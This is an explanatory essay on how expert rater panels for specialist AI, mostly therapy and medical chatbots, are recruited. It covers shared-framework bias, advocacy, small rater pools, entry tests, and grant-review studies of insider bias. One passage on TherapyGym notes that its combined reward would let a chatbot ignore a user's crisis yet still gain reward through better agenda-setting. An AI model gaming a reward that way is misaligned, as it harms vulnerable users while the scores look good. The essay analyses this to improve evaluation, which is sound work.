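# Recruiting expert evaluators for specialist AI when the experts also advocate the methods being tested

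## Why specialist AI is graded by practitioners, and the two problems this creates

A specialist AI system is one built or used for work that normally requires professional training, such as proposing a diagnosis, drafting a contract or holding a therapy session. To evaluate it, developers and researchers usually ask people with that training to score its outputs. Anyone who scores the outputs is a rater, and the raters whose scores go into one evaluation make up its panel.

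Choosing a panel is hard because the people who know enough to judge the system often practise the method it imitates, and some have built a career on it. There are also few of them, and their time is expensive.

### Work without an answer key

Some specialist work can be checked later. If a program reads a scan as cancer, a biopsy can usually confirm or rule out the diagnosis. If it cites a court ruling, a clerk can look the ruling up. Much of the rest can't be checked this way. When someone writes that they feel hopeless, clinicians could write several quite different good replies, and whether one of them helped depends on what the person does over the following weeks. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) quotes a psychiatrist: "There's no blood test for a good response." Even the standard questionnaires for depression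 rely on what patients report about themselves, and biological tests mostly rule out other explanations.

So the experts' scores take the place of an answer key. A reply counts as good if clinicians rate it highly, and much then depends on that rating.

Specialist AI depends on practitioners' judgment first in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who had by then reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Researchers at the company turn the physicians' comments into more scoring criteria.

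Expert judgment also goes into training. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians revised scoring criteria that a program had drafted, and a model trained on the revised criteria did better on HealthBench than one trained on the drafts. Physicians also wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the result shows that using physicians' judgment in training raises a score that other physicians defined, but not whether patients would fare better.

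Some AI developers also claim that their models match or beat professionals. OpenAI asked physicians to answer health questions in writing, with unlimited time and web access but no AI, and had a separate panel of physicians compare their answers with its models' answers. The panel preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to the physicians'. Two months earlier, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 on a harder benchmark, against 43.7 for physicians' own answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* points out that OpenAI built that benchmark itself.

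Ratings also affect whether a product is released. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians helped with its mental health work by writing ideal answers, rating the models' responses or giving advice. It also reports that the company checks new models before release using tests developed with its clinicians.

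### What raters bring with them

Reliability and validity are separate qualities of a panel's scores. Reliability is how closely the scores would match those given by other raters of the same kind. Validity is how well the scores track the quality they are meant to measure. If five examiners all reward neat handwriting, their marks on a pile of essays will be reliable because they agree closely, but nearly worthless as a measure of how well the students argue.

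A practitioner's framework can sway their rating of professional work much as handwriting can sway a grader, though it is usually a more respectable influence. A framework is the set of assumptions, methods and standards by which a practitioner judges work. Official guidelines shape it, but as Jafari and colleagues note, so do a clinician's working life, personal history and culture. An insider is a rater who practises the method that the AI imitates. An outsider is qualified in the wider field but does not practise that method. Outsiders also have frameworks, but different ones.

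An insider normally knows the method, judges by its standards and has a stake in its success. These come together so often that people treat them as one thing, but each can occur alone:

- **Knowledge.** A historian of medicine may know the theory of the four humours well enough to tell whether a physician of 1600 prescribed correctly by it. She would never judge a treatment that way herself, and her career does not depend on the theory's good name.
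- **Standards.** A hospital auditor works from a checklist that one school of therapy drew up, and marks a session down if the therapist set no homework. She could not run such a session or explain the reason for homework, and she does not mind whether the school flourishes.
- **Stake.** An investor owns part of a chain of clinics that sells the therapy. He cannot tell a skilful session from a clumsy one and has no view of what skill would consist in, but he would like the therapy to do well.

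Advocacy means a rater's commitment to a method's success, or stake in it. The obvious form is financial, but it can also be professional standing or a conviction the rater has defended in print for twenty years. Advocacy and reliance on a method's framework need different remedies. A developer can ask raters to declare a financial interest, but no declaration will remove a framework, and a rater with nothing to gain may still judge entirely by the method's own standards.

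Suppose a chatbot conducts sessions according to one school of talking therapy, which has its own training institute, textbook and scale for rating sessions. The best-qualified raters for this chatbot are therapists of that school. They know what a session should contain, they believe such sessions are good for people, and most earn their living by providing them. Their stake could bias them for or against the chatbot, since its success would make their method look good but a cheap chatbot might take their patients.

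Real evaluations come close to this. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on a patient's habits of thought and action. Two licensed practitioners with CBT training scored 116 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, without knowing which model had produced each one. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which CBT supervisors also use to assess human therapists. It scores eleven skills, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework, from 0 to 6. Huang and colleagues checked an automatic judge against these scores and used the judge's verdicts to train a new chatbot. The chatbot's training therefore relied on a judge validated against one school's standards, as two people applied them. This doesn't make the scores wrong, since the two practitioners were well placed to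 say whether a chatbot was doing CBT.

### Following the method and helping the patient

A panel could be asked whether the invented chatbot follows the method faithfully (fidelity) or whether its answer serves the patient (benefit). A single rating of "quality" doesn't distinguish between the two.

A therapy session can follow its method, with activity planning in the right place, and still produce a plan that is useless to the patient. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which patients plan rewarding activities and carry them out. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* reports an evaluation in which a chatbot delivered 48 sessions of this treatment to artificial users. Clinical experts gave the chatbot a mean fidelity score of 4.03 out of 6, and 13 of the method's 14 components scored above the satisfactory mark. But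 the experts also noted that the chatbot often accepted whatever activity the user proposed without checking that it was feasible or suited that user.

Huang and colleagues scored safety as well as fidelity. Their raters flagged four kinds of unsafe behaviour, including giving medical opinions and failing to address a crisis. Training, however, combined the two sets of scores into one reward. Each safety flag subtracted 0.1 from the reward, while one extra point on a single skill added a sixth, or about 0.17. A chatbot could therefore ignore a crisis and still gain reward overall by setting a slightly better agenda. Both measures did improve on human ratings, with the average skill score rising from 0.15 to 0.57 of the maximum and the rate of safety violations falling from 0.38 to 0.20. But avoiding four kinds of failure is much easier than helping someone, and the study could not measure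 whether patients got better because they were simulated.

Research on human therapists gives only modest grounds for hoping that fidelity predicts benefit, which would let a panel of insiders judge both at once. Researchers divide fidelity into adherence, which is whether the therapist does what the method prescribes, and competence, which is how well the therapist does it. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies in which trained raters or experts had scored recordings or transcripts of sessions. Adherence had no significant association with patient outcomes. Competence had a small one, with a correlation of 0.17, or about 3 per cent of the variation in outcomes, but only in studies whose analysis ignored which patients shared a therapist. Measures that combined adherence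 and competence and also checked that the treatment differed from other therapies were slightly better predictors, with correlations of 0.15 and 0.23 depending on the design.

Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, studied whether patients at two Stockholm clinics improved more when their therapists were rated higher. Psychologists who taught advanced CBT rated the therapists' adherence to the method from a recording of each patient's fifth session. Competence was rated from a role-play with a standardised patient, someone trained to play the part. The 85 patients improved a good deal on average, but neither rating was associated with how much they improved.

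These findings have limits. About three-quarters of the Stockholm therapists passed the threshold for competence, so the study had few poor ones to compare with the rest, and one session is a small sample of a course of treatment. An earlier analysis that pooled CBT studies, cited by Power and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.38 between competence and outcome in depression, though it covered only seven studies across all disorders. A chatbot may also fail in ways that no trained therapist would, and fidelity could matter a great deal when performance is that poor. Still, a high fidelity score from experts is weak evidence that patients will benefit, and a developer who wants to claim benefit needs to assess it separately.

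### A shared error and a small pool

Suppose the school behind the invented chatbot overrates homework, so its therapists score a session one point too high whenever the chatbot sets some. If some therapists are also stricter than others, averaging over many of them will smooth out those differences, but the extra point will remain because every score contains it. Scores for these sessions will be one point too high on average, whether there are three raters or three hundred. Shared-framework bias is this kind of error, which raters have in common because they judge by the same framework. Close agreement among raters does not expose the bias and can make it harder to suspect.

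In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists in that tradition scored reports by 16 AI models and 60 of its physicians, without knowing who had written which. The specialists agreed closely, and the best model beat the physicians' average in 58 of 60 cases. But most of the leading models prescribed more ingredients and larger total doses than the physicians did, and occasionally included substances from protected animals, such as pangolin scales. Xie and colleagues concluded that high expert scores did not necessarily mean a match with real practice. Comparing the models' prescriptions with the physicians' still uses the tradition's own practice as the standard. The specialists can judge whether a prescription suits the syndrome named in the report, but they are poorly placed to discover whether that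 syndrome is a bad guide to treatment. An error of this kind could have passed unnoticed, though the study does not show that the panel made one.

The other problem is the shortage of expert graders. HealthBench drew on far more physicians than most evaluations can, and *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines grades from 186 of them. Yet each case, meaning one answer checked against one criterion, typically had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Expert graders are scarcer in psychotherapy. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) had 318 usable recordings of hour-long sessions from a trial, but its evaluation set contained 30 supervisor-rated sessions, only 10 of which had ratings from two supervisors.

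With so few raters, the result depends on which experts agreed to take part. If one therapist gives a session 5 out of 6 and another gives it 3, the session scores 4. If the second therapist had been as generous as the first, the same session would have scored 5. Training the raters together does not always fix this. The three psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues recruited still agreed poorly after a joint calibration session.

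The obvious remedy for either problem tends to make the other worse. Suppose twelve therapists of the invented school are willing to rate the chatbot, but nine of them teach at its institute, wrote part of its textbook or supervise trainees for a fee. Excluding those nine leaves three raters, who still share the school's framework. If the developer excludes all insiders, it must turn to outsiders, who are easier to find but may not notice when the chatbot departs from the method. If it instead asks the institute to circulate an invitation, thirty therapists may come forward. Their average rating will be much steadier than that of three, but it will still include the full extra point for homework because they learned from the same teachers.

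How much this matters depends on whether the panel is judging fidelity or benefit. For fidelity, the developer wants to know whether the chatbot meets the school's standards, so raters who share those standards are applying the right ones. The worry is mainly advocacy, because a therapist who wants the chatbot to succeed or fail may score it accordingly. For benefit, the standards themselves are in doubt, so the shared view of twelve therapists from one school should count as fewer than twelve independent opinions.

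## Where expert raters come from and what each route selects for

A developer that needs therapists or physicians to rate its system seldom has a list of the whole profession to sample from, so it asks the people it can reach. How it recruits them affects which frameworks are represented on the panel and what its members stand to gain or lose.

### Authors and their colleagues

The easiest way for researchers to staff a task with people who understand it is to do the work themselves. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could restore missing code from published research on language models. Twelve experienced researchers in that field were both co-authors and annotators. They chose the papers, got the original code to run, removed a function from it and wrote the tests that a replacement would have to pass.

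Authors who rate for their own paper know the subject and are available when a question comes up. But they thought the question was worth a paper, so this route excludes anyone who considers the exercise misconceived. They also know which result would make the paper interesting. These problems could do only limited harm in *LMR-BENCH*, because one of its two checks runs the new code and compares the output with the original's. There is no such check for a reply to someone who feels hopeless, so an author's idea of a good reply would directly affect the score.

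Some raters are colleagues or students, who are one step further removed from the research team. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a lead expert and four others labelled tweets for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise unstated. Three of the four came from the university and were paid. The lead expert explained the guidelines to them, then corrected systematic errors in their practice labels. This is a sensible way to make five raters consistent, but a rater who consistently reads arguments differently from the lead expert will look the same as one making systematic errors, so all five can end up applying the lead expert's framework.

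Recruiting through hospital contacts probably has a similar effect, since physicians in one department follow the same protocols and often trained under the same people. It leaves out clinicians in private practice and anyone at a hospital where the researchers know nobody. It could also bias medical AI benchmarks as a whole. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026) surveyed 388 of these benchmarks and found that the first-listed institution was in the United States for 37 per cent and in China for 32 per cent. If most of those teams recruited close to home, much of the standard for medical AI reflects how medicine is practised in those two countries.

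### Physicians who work with the developer

HealthBench drew on a far wider group of experts than any contact list would provide. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built the benchmark with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and covered 49 languages and 26 specialties. It has 48,562 scoring criteria, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one.

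The 262 physicians are unlikely to share the habits of one hospital. But if they were spread evenly, each specialty would have about ten, so a method that only a small minority of psychiatrists practise might have nobody to represent it.

This route favours commitment to the developer. OpenAI gives the same numbers of countries, languages and specialties for the network whose feedback informs how ChatGPT answers health questions. So largely the same pool of physicians seems to shape the model's answers and set the test for them, which should raise the model's score whether or not the physicians' preferences are right. The separate panel that compared OpenAI's models with physicians across 3,500 responses was not judging its own answers, but it may have come from the same network.

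OpenAI reported that ChatGPT for Clinicians beat physicians on HealthBench Professional, a harder benchmark with a more elaborate design. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, 190 physicians in 50 countries contributed. One physician held a conversation with the model, wrote grading criteria for it and rated the answer from 1 to 7. Another physician then reviewed the example for realism, difficulty and the quality of the criteria, and a final adjudication settled anything still unclear. At least three physicians therefore handled every example, and 525 of 15,079 candidates were kept. About a third of those came from physicians trying to make the model fail, and the rest came from physicians using ChatGPT for Clinicians in their ordinary clinical, academic or research work.

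Using three physicians per example protects well against one person's mistake, but much less against a preference shared by the product's users. On writing and documentation tasks, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 64.1, physicians scored 32.1, and the underlying model on its own scored 34.6. The scores would look like this if the product were fitted to its users' idea of a good clinical note, but also if it simply wrote better notes.

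*InclusionMed* compared ten leading models on HealthBench Professional, and OpenAI's two took the first two places in all six named specialties. On PhysicianBench, where a different team tests models as agents inside an electronic health record, the same two models came seventh and ninth. This is far from proof that the choice of physicians favoured OpenAI, because discussing a case and working through a patient's record are different skills. OpenMFM also notes that the HealthBench Professional physicians rated difficulty against OpenAI's models, so the benchmark may contain more cases that those models handle poorly, which would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Still, such a large change in ranking between benchmarks is a reason to recruit raters from more than one developer's circle.

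Other companies' panels are much smaller. For *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, recruited four clinicians to rate health summaries that Google's Gemini had written from the data of 31 real people. Each person had three summaries, one based on the raw wearable data, one that also used the new system's predictions and one that used actual measurements. The clinicians answered five questions about every summary, such as whether it was relevant or could do harm, which produced 1,860 ratings but from only four clinical outlooks. The work took more than 40 hours, or over six minutes for each reading of a summary.

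### Marketplaces, societies and open calls

Paid marketplaces have the advantage of reaching strangers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set the values of their language models, describes an early example. OpenAI used 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI for InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained on human ratings. Three-quarters were under 35, and more than half were in South-East Asia.

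Those contractors were general raters, and a marketplace for physicians would supply a different mix, but the same mechanism should apply. A marketplace attracts people who find the fee worth their time, which probably means more trainees, part-time workers and recently retired clinicians, and fewer consultants with a full clinic. Raters hired this way may have no stake in any school of therapy, but they want to be hired again, which gives them a reason to give scores that the client will find reasonable.

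A professional society can reach practitioners whom no developer knows, but which practitioners it reaches depends on its purpose. A national college of psychiatrists has members from many schools, while the training institute of the invented school of therapy exists to spread one method. An invitation through the institute's mailing list would mostly recruit people who believe in that method and earn their living from it. The list would also leave out an unusually valuable group, the therapists who trained at the institute and know the method as well as anyone, but left after some years of practice because they had lost faith in it.

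Open calls can bring in critics whom the organisers would never have thought to ask. *InclusionMed*, for example, invites anyone interested in medical AI evaluation to submit a benchmark, propose an idea, correct an entry with evidence or offer expert guidance. The team and each contributor agree on the contributor's role, and settle credit before publication. Open calls are likely to attract people with spare time and people with strong feelings about AI, for or against, more than clinicians with no particular opinion.

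### Experience with AI as a condition of entry

Some evaluations require raters to have used AI. In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose experts for POLLUX, a benchmark of how well language models write in Russian, with tasks that range from legal documents to poetry. Candidates needed a relevant education and professional experience, for example as journalists, lawyers or university lecturers. They also had to use language models and know the basics of fine-tuning. Ideally, they had also helped write training data.

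The third condition is defensible, since someone who has never used a chatbot may not know which errors to look for, but it also excludes any lawyer or writer who avoids AI on principle. The Decoder cites a 2026 American Medical Association survey in which 72 per cent of US doctors used AI, so the same rule in American medicine would exclude more than a quarter of the profession. Some of those doctors will be sceptics, and others may work where no such tool is available.

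Sceptics can drop out even where no rule excludes them. In OpenAI's account, quoted by TechTarget, "physician advisors" tested ChatGPT for Clinicians "in their daily work" before its launch. Doctors who would not use a chatbot for clinical work had no daily use to report, so they did not contribute to the trial's near-perfect ratings.

It is plausible that these filters raise scores, but this is an inference. The POLLUX results count somewhat against its simplest version, in which people who use AI like whatever AI writes. The experts scored answers blind, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2, and gave human-written answers an average of 1.553, just above the best model's 1.542. They rated human translations far above the best model's, at 1.743 against 1.433, but rated all seven models above humans at general-purpose brainstorming. They also did not obviously favour GigaChat, which came fourth of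 the seven models. All the listed authors work at Sber, the Russian bank that makes it. But a panel of non-users might have marked every model lower. To find out, a developer would have to recruit a second panel without the rule and have it score the same answers.

### What credentials and entry tests establish

A licence or diploma shows that someone has completed training in a framework, usually to the satisfaction of examiners who share it. This is close to what a developer needs from a panel that judges fidelity to the framework. It is weaker evidence that the person can score other people's work consistently, a skill few professions teach.

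Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts to judge supportive replies in 200 conversations, using questions from four scoring frameworks. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree completely. The experts' median kappa was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply contained and 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's experience. Since the experts and their qualifications were the same in both cases, the difference came from the question. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more when there was something definite in the text to look for. Expertise also mattered, since the experts agreed with one another more closely than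 they did with untrained online workers.

Because credentials leave this gap, many evaluations add an entry test, and some of these test knowledge. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) let people evaluate videos explaining research papers only if they could answer seven of ten background questions about each paper from memory. A rater can pass a test like this and still disagree with the organisers about what makes a good explanation.

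Other tests select for attitude explicitly, because candidates must agree with the people in charge to get in. Candidates for POLLUX scored sample texts and had to reach a 0.7 match with reference answers prepared by each field's supervisor. Where a score differed, the supervisor read the candidate's comments to see how serious the difference was. Meta's report on its language model, *Llama 2* (2023), describes a test in which candidates graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and passed if they agreed with the company's team on more than 26. OpenAI also screened its InstructGPT contractors partly on whether they ranked answers as its own researchers did.

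The pressure to agree can continue after raters are admitted. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in online comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, required a kappa of at least 0.65 from everyone it admitted. The organisers then hid comments with known labels in the work. They paused any rater whose agreement fell below the required level, retrained that rater on the ambiguous cases and required them to qualify again.

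A test of agreement removes careless people, as intended, but it can also remove dissenters. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of social norms in everyday physical situations, screened 350 people from the online platform Prolific and passed 33 per cent. Candidates had to follow instructions carefully and identify the best action in a scene. They could fail the second requirement through inattention or because they had grown up with different manners.

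The invented school of therapy shows how this could distort an expert panel. Suppose its institute sets an entry test of 20 recorded sessions with a pass mark of 0.7, and in seven of them the score depends on whether the therapist assigned homework. A therapist who doubts the value of homework but otherwise agrees with the institute matches the reference on 13 of the 20 sessions, or 0.65. She fails, as does every colleague who shares her doubt, so the remaining panel will agree closely about homework. That may be the right outcome if the panel is judging fidelity to the school's method, but if it is judging whether the chatbot helps patients, the developer has excluded the people most likely to notice a mistake.

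Strict tests also shrink an already small pool of experts. After its examination, POLLUX generally had two experts to score each answer on a given criterion. For programming and science problems, it had too few specialists and relied on a single expert's score.

### What evaluations publish about their raters

A reader can allow for these effects only if the evaluation describes its panel. The table sets out the main details for six evaluations.

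| Evaluation | Raters | Who they were and how they qualified | Tie to the developer or method | Other details published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, as described by Fierce Healthcare | 262 | Physicians working with OpenAI | OpenAI built the benchmark and tests its own models on it | Countries, languages and specialties |
| HealthBench Professional, as described by OpenMFM | 190, with at least three per example | Physicians, many of them using the product; specialists wrote the comparison answers | OpenAI built the benchmark, and an OpenAI model applies the criteria | Countries and stages of review |
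| Wearable health summaries, by Narayanswamy and colleagues | 4 | Clinicians whom the researchers recruited | Most authors work at Google, which made the system | Hours, number of ratings and questions asked |
| Empathic replies, by Kumar and colleagues | 3 | Experts in empathic communication | The team devised one of the four scoring frameworks | Ratings per expert and agreement on each question |
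| POLLUX, by Martynov and colleagues | Ten expert panels, usually with two raters per score | Education, professional experience and use of language models; a 0.7 match in an examination | The authors work at Sber, which makes one of the models tested | Pay for writing the tasks, and instructions to raters |
| *LMR-BENCH*, by Yan and colleagues | 12 | Experienced researchers on language models | All twelve were co-authors | Rules for choosing papers |

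The largest survey of what studies report about their raters comes from research on language technology. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported how researchers recruited people, what expertise those people had and how much they rated, but often left out their training, pay, language proficiency and level of agreement. The gaps were worst in studies that evaluated a model, though reporting improved over the period.

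Kunilovskaya and colleagues checked the model's extraction against 72 hand-coded tasks. The model's answers matched the final human answers about as well as the human coders' answers matched one another, but that agreement was only moderate, so the broad pattern is safer to rely on than any single percentage. Their scheme sorts 26 items under seven headings, including recruitment, pay and quality control. It has no heading for conflict of interest, though a rater's ties to the developer may matter as much as her degree.

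*InclusionMed* counted the materials available for 388 medical AI benchmarks, not the raters. Only 104 benchmarks supplied enough for someone else to repeat the evaluation directly, and 93 had released nothing that would help. Without the questions, answers and scoring rules, another team cannot give the same work to a panel recruited by a different route and check whether the scores change.

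## How belonging to a field changes an expert's ratings

Recruiting a panel of insiders affects the result only if insiders score differently from other qualified people. Studies of grant reviewers and forensic psychologists suggest that belonging to a field, or to a side, changes scores. Experts sometimes favour work close to their own and sometimes mark it more harshly.

### Training, stake and self-selection

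Suppose therapists of the invented school score a session one point higher than outsiders do whenever the chatbot sets homework. Their supervisors might have taught them to look for homework, so a session without it seems unfinished. They might have a stake in the result, since a good one for the chatbot would help the school fill its courses. Or they might have favoured homework all along and chosen this school because they like structured tasks, while people who find such tasks patronising trained elsewhere. In that case, neither their training nor their stake would explain the higher scores.

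Each explanation fits the extra point equally well, so the gap between the two groups' averages can't show which is right. A study of training's effect would need ratings from before people had any training. If the institute had more applicants than places and chose among them by lottery, researchers could have both the accepted and rejected applicants score the same recordings before the course and again a year later. If only the accepted applicants came to reward homework, something about joining the school would have changed them. If the applicants already rewarded it more than other psychology graduates did, self-selection would explain at least part of the gap.

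To isolate the effect of a stake on ratings, researchers would have to vary what raters stand to gain while keeping their training the same. They could ask therapists from the school to score the same sessions and tell a random half of the therapists that a high score would win the institute a contract. Comparing current members with former ones is easier but less convincing. Former members have the training without the stake, but some left because they had stopped believing in the method.

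The three causes can also build on one another. Someone who likes homework joins the school, learns to look for homework, and ten years later has a practice that depends on it.

### Li's model of an interested reviewer

The most detailed attempt to separate insiders' knowledge from their preferences comes from grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score applications for biomedical research funding. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) found that these reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), sets out the model behind the analysis.

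In the model, an application has a true quality, Q, that nobody can observe. The committee gains Q if it funds the application and U if it spends the money elsewhere. U is higher than the quality of an average application, so the committee will refuse unless it learns something encouraging. It relies on a reviewer, who forms an imperfect estimate of Q. Her estimate is more precise when the application is related to her own work, but then she also receives a private payoff, B, if the committee funds it, whatever its quality. She recommends the application or doesn't, and the committee cannot check her advice.

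When an application is unrelated, the reviewer wants what the committee wants, so she recommends it if she estimates its quality above U. She recommends a related application if her estimate is above U − B. If U is 60 and B is 5, she recommends any related application she rates above 55, and she recommends those between 55 and 60 only because of her private benefit. But her better knowledge also lets her reject some weak applications that an unrelated reviewer would have overrated, and recognise some strong ones he would have missed.

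The committee may follow the expert's advice even though it knows about her bias, B. As long as B is small compared with what she knows, the applications she recommends are worth more than U on average. Above a certain level of B, they no longer are, and the committee does better to ignore her advice and refuse the applications.

Bias and expertise should affect the committee's decisions differently. A positive bias (B) raises the chance of funding for related applications at every level of quality. Expertise raises it for strong related applications and lowers it for weak ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart. B could also be negative, since a reviewer may see people in her own area as competitors.

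B covers more than financial interest. In the 2013 draft, Li quotes a reviewer specializing in neurotoxicology who admits to thinking that "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science." This view might come from years of training, from wanting more money for the field, or from the fascination that first drew the reviewer to it. The model would include all of these in B, so an estimate of B can't show which one produced it.

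### What the NIH decisions showed

To apply the model, Li assembled almost 100,000 applications with their scores, the applicants' names and the names of everyone on the committee. She also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. The grants were large, and applicants often had preliminary results so advanced that they published the work even without the money. Li therefore matched application titles to articles that the same people published soon after the review, before a grant could have made much difference, and counted how often other scientists later cited those articles.

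She treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so applicants with related reviewers may win more grants simply because they are better scientists.

Li got around the problem by using the make-up of the committees. Each had 15 to 30 "permanent" members, who served for four years, and 10 to 20 "temporary" members, whom the NIH called in as needed. The two groups had similar scientific records, but permanent members had more influence and wrote most of the initial assessments. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. For example, if two permanent members have cited one applicant and two temporary members have cited another, the applicants should be about equally good, but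 the first has more influential reviewers.

The final analysis covered 93,558 applications. Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 of a percentage point, from an average of 21.4 per cent. As a check, Li compared the same applicants across meetings and found that each extra reviewer who had cited them, permanent or not, added about 0.6 of a point.

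Both bias and expertise contributed. Related applicants had a better chance of funding regardless of quality, but quality also affected their chances more. A rise of one standard deviation in quality, or 51 citations, increased the chance of funding by 1.6 percentage points when one permanent member had cited the applicant, but by only 0.7 when one temporary member had. The weakest quarter of applications gained nothing detectable from having powerful related reviewers, while the strongest quarter gained nearly 2 percentage points for each one. Bias alone should have helped the weak applications and better information alone should have hurt them, so a result near zero is consistent with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

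Li then simulated what the committees would have funded if they had treated related applicants as unrelated. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have earned about 3 per cent fewer citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary for general readers, gives the same figure for the loss in average quality if the NIH excluded closely linked reviewers. In the published abstract, Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, which is a fair description of a 3 per cent difference. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she argued more bluntly against strict rules on conflicts of interest: "You lose too much information."

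Li measured quality by citations, most of which presumably come from scientists in the same area. If a whole subfield overrates a line of research, its members will recommend grants for it and later cite the results, making the reviewers' judgments look accurate. The study can therefore detect when a reviewer favours her field more than later citations justify, but not when she shares an error with the scientists who cite the work. In the terms used for the therapy chatbot, Li's result is better evidence that insiders can judge fidelity than that they can judge benefit.

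Citations also don't measure the effect on people who never apply. Li told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. She suggested to Kellogg Insight that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less work into their research and applications. If so, some of the harm from bias occurs before reviewers see any applications.

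### Why close reviewers can be harsher

Li's reviewers helped people in their own area. But in a randomised study of a similar process, experts gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own work. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school that was offering grants for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of its researchers, including some who had published on the disease and some who had no connection with it. The organisers randomly assigned each researcher 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. The researchers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and the applicants didn't know who their judges were.

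Boudreau and colleagues measured the intellectual distance between a proposal and an evaluator by comparing the proposal with the evaluator's own publications, using the standard keywords that librarians use to index medical research. Moving from the closest pairings to the most distant raised the score by 1.1 points, a large effect given that scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after adjusting for differences between proposals and between evaluators. When a simulation used the scores that the closest experts would have given, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average, in a competition with 12 prizes.

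Three theories predicted different results:

- **Noise.** If distant evaluators merely know less, their scores should be more scattered, but their average should be about the same as the experts'.
- **Private interest.** Evaluators might promote their own school of thought, which would raise the scores of close proposals, or mark down competitors, which would lower them.
- **Expert perception.** Specialists notice more of everything in a proposal. If its merits are plain to any scientist but its flaws are subtle, the extra details they notice will mostly be flaws, and their scores will fall.

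Boudreau and colleagues concluded that expert perception fitted their results best and that neither noise nor private interest could explain them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that evaluators close to a proposal's field simply read worse proposals. But an evaluator who can't see a rival's name can still recognise a rival idea and might mark it down, so ruling out private interest depends on the other patterns the team examined.

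Whether an evaluator had ever published on the disease had almost no correlation with the scores (0.03), while the finer measure based on keywords had a correlation of 0.15. These unadjusted correlations suggest that a broad label such as "insider" or "outsider" can miss most of the effect. For example, two therapists may both count as CBT practitioners though one treats panic attacks and the other insomnia, and they may notice different faults in a chatbot's handling of panic.

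Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, meaning those with many pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misread ideas from outside the established approach because they interpret them by what they already know. But the researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, and they accept that highly novel proposals may have been less promising. If a chatbot did something that no therapist of its school would do, a low score could likewise mean that the experts had seen a mistake or just something unfamiliar.

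Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, also found harsher scoring when reviewers knew who the applicants were. In 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical grant applications, reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly tended to give harsher scores. The study had no random assignment, and people who think highly of their expertise may be strict about everything. The seniority of the reviewer and the applicant could also alter the pattern, which Gallo and colleagues took as a possible sign that social networks influenced scores.

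These results can be reconciled with Li's. Li defined closeness by citations, which often reflect a professional connection, while Boudreau and colleagues defined it by subject. More importantly, the NIH destroyed the individual scores after each meeting, so Li could see only what the committee decided. A specialist reading an application alone may find more faults than anyone else, but still persuade the committee to fund it by explaining why the faults don't matter. On most panels for specialist AI, experts score outputs separately and never meet. These panels are more like the medical school's evaluators than an NIH committee, so a developer shouldn't assume that insiders will be generous.

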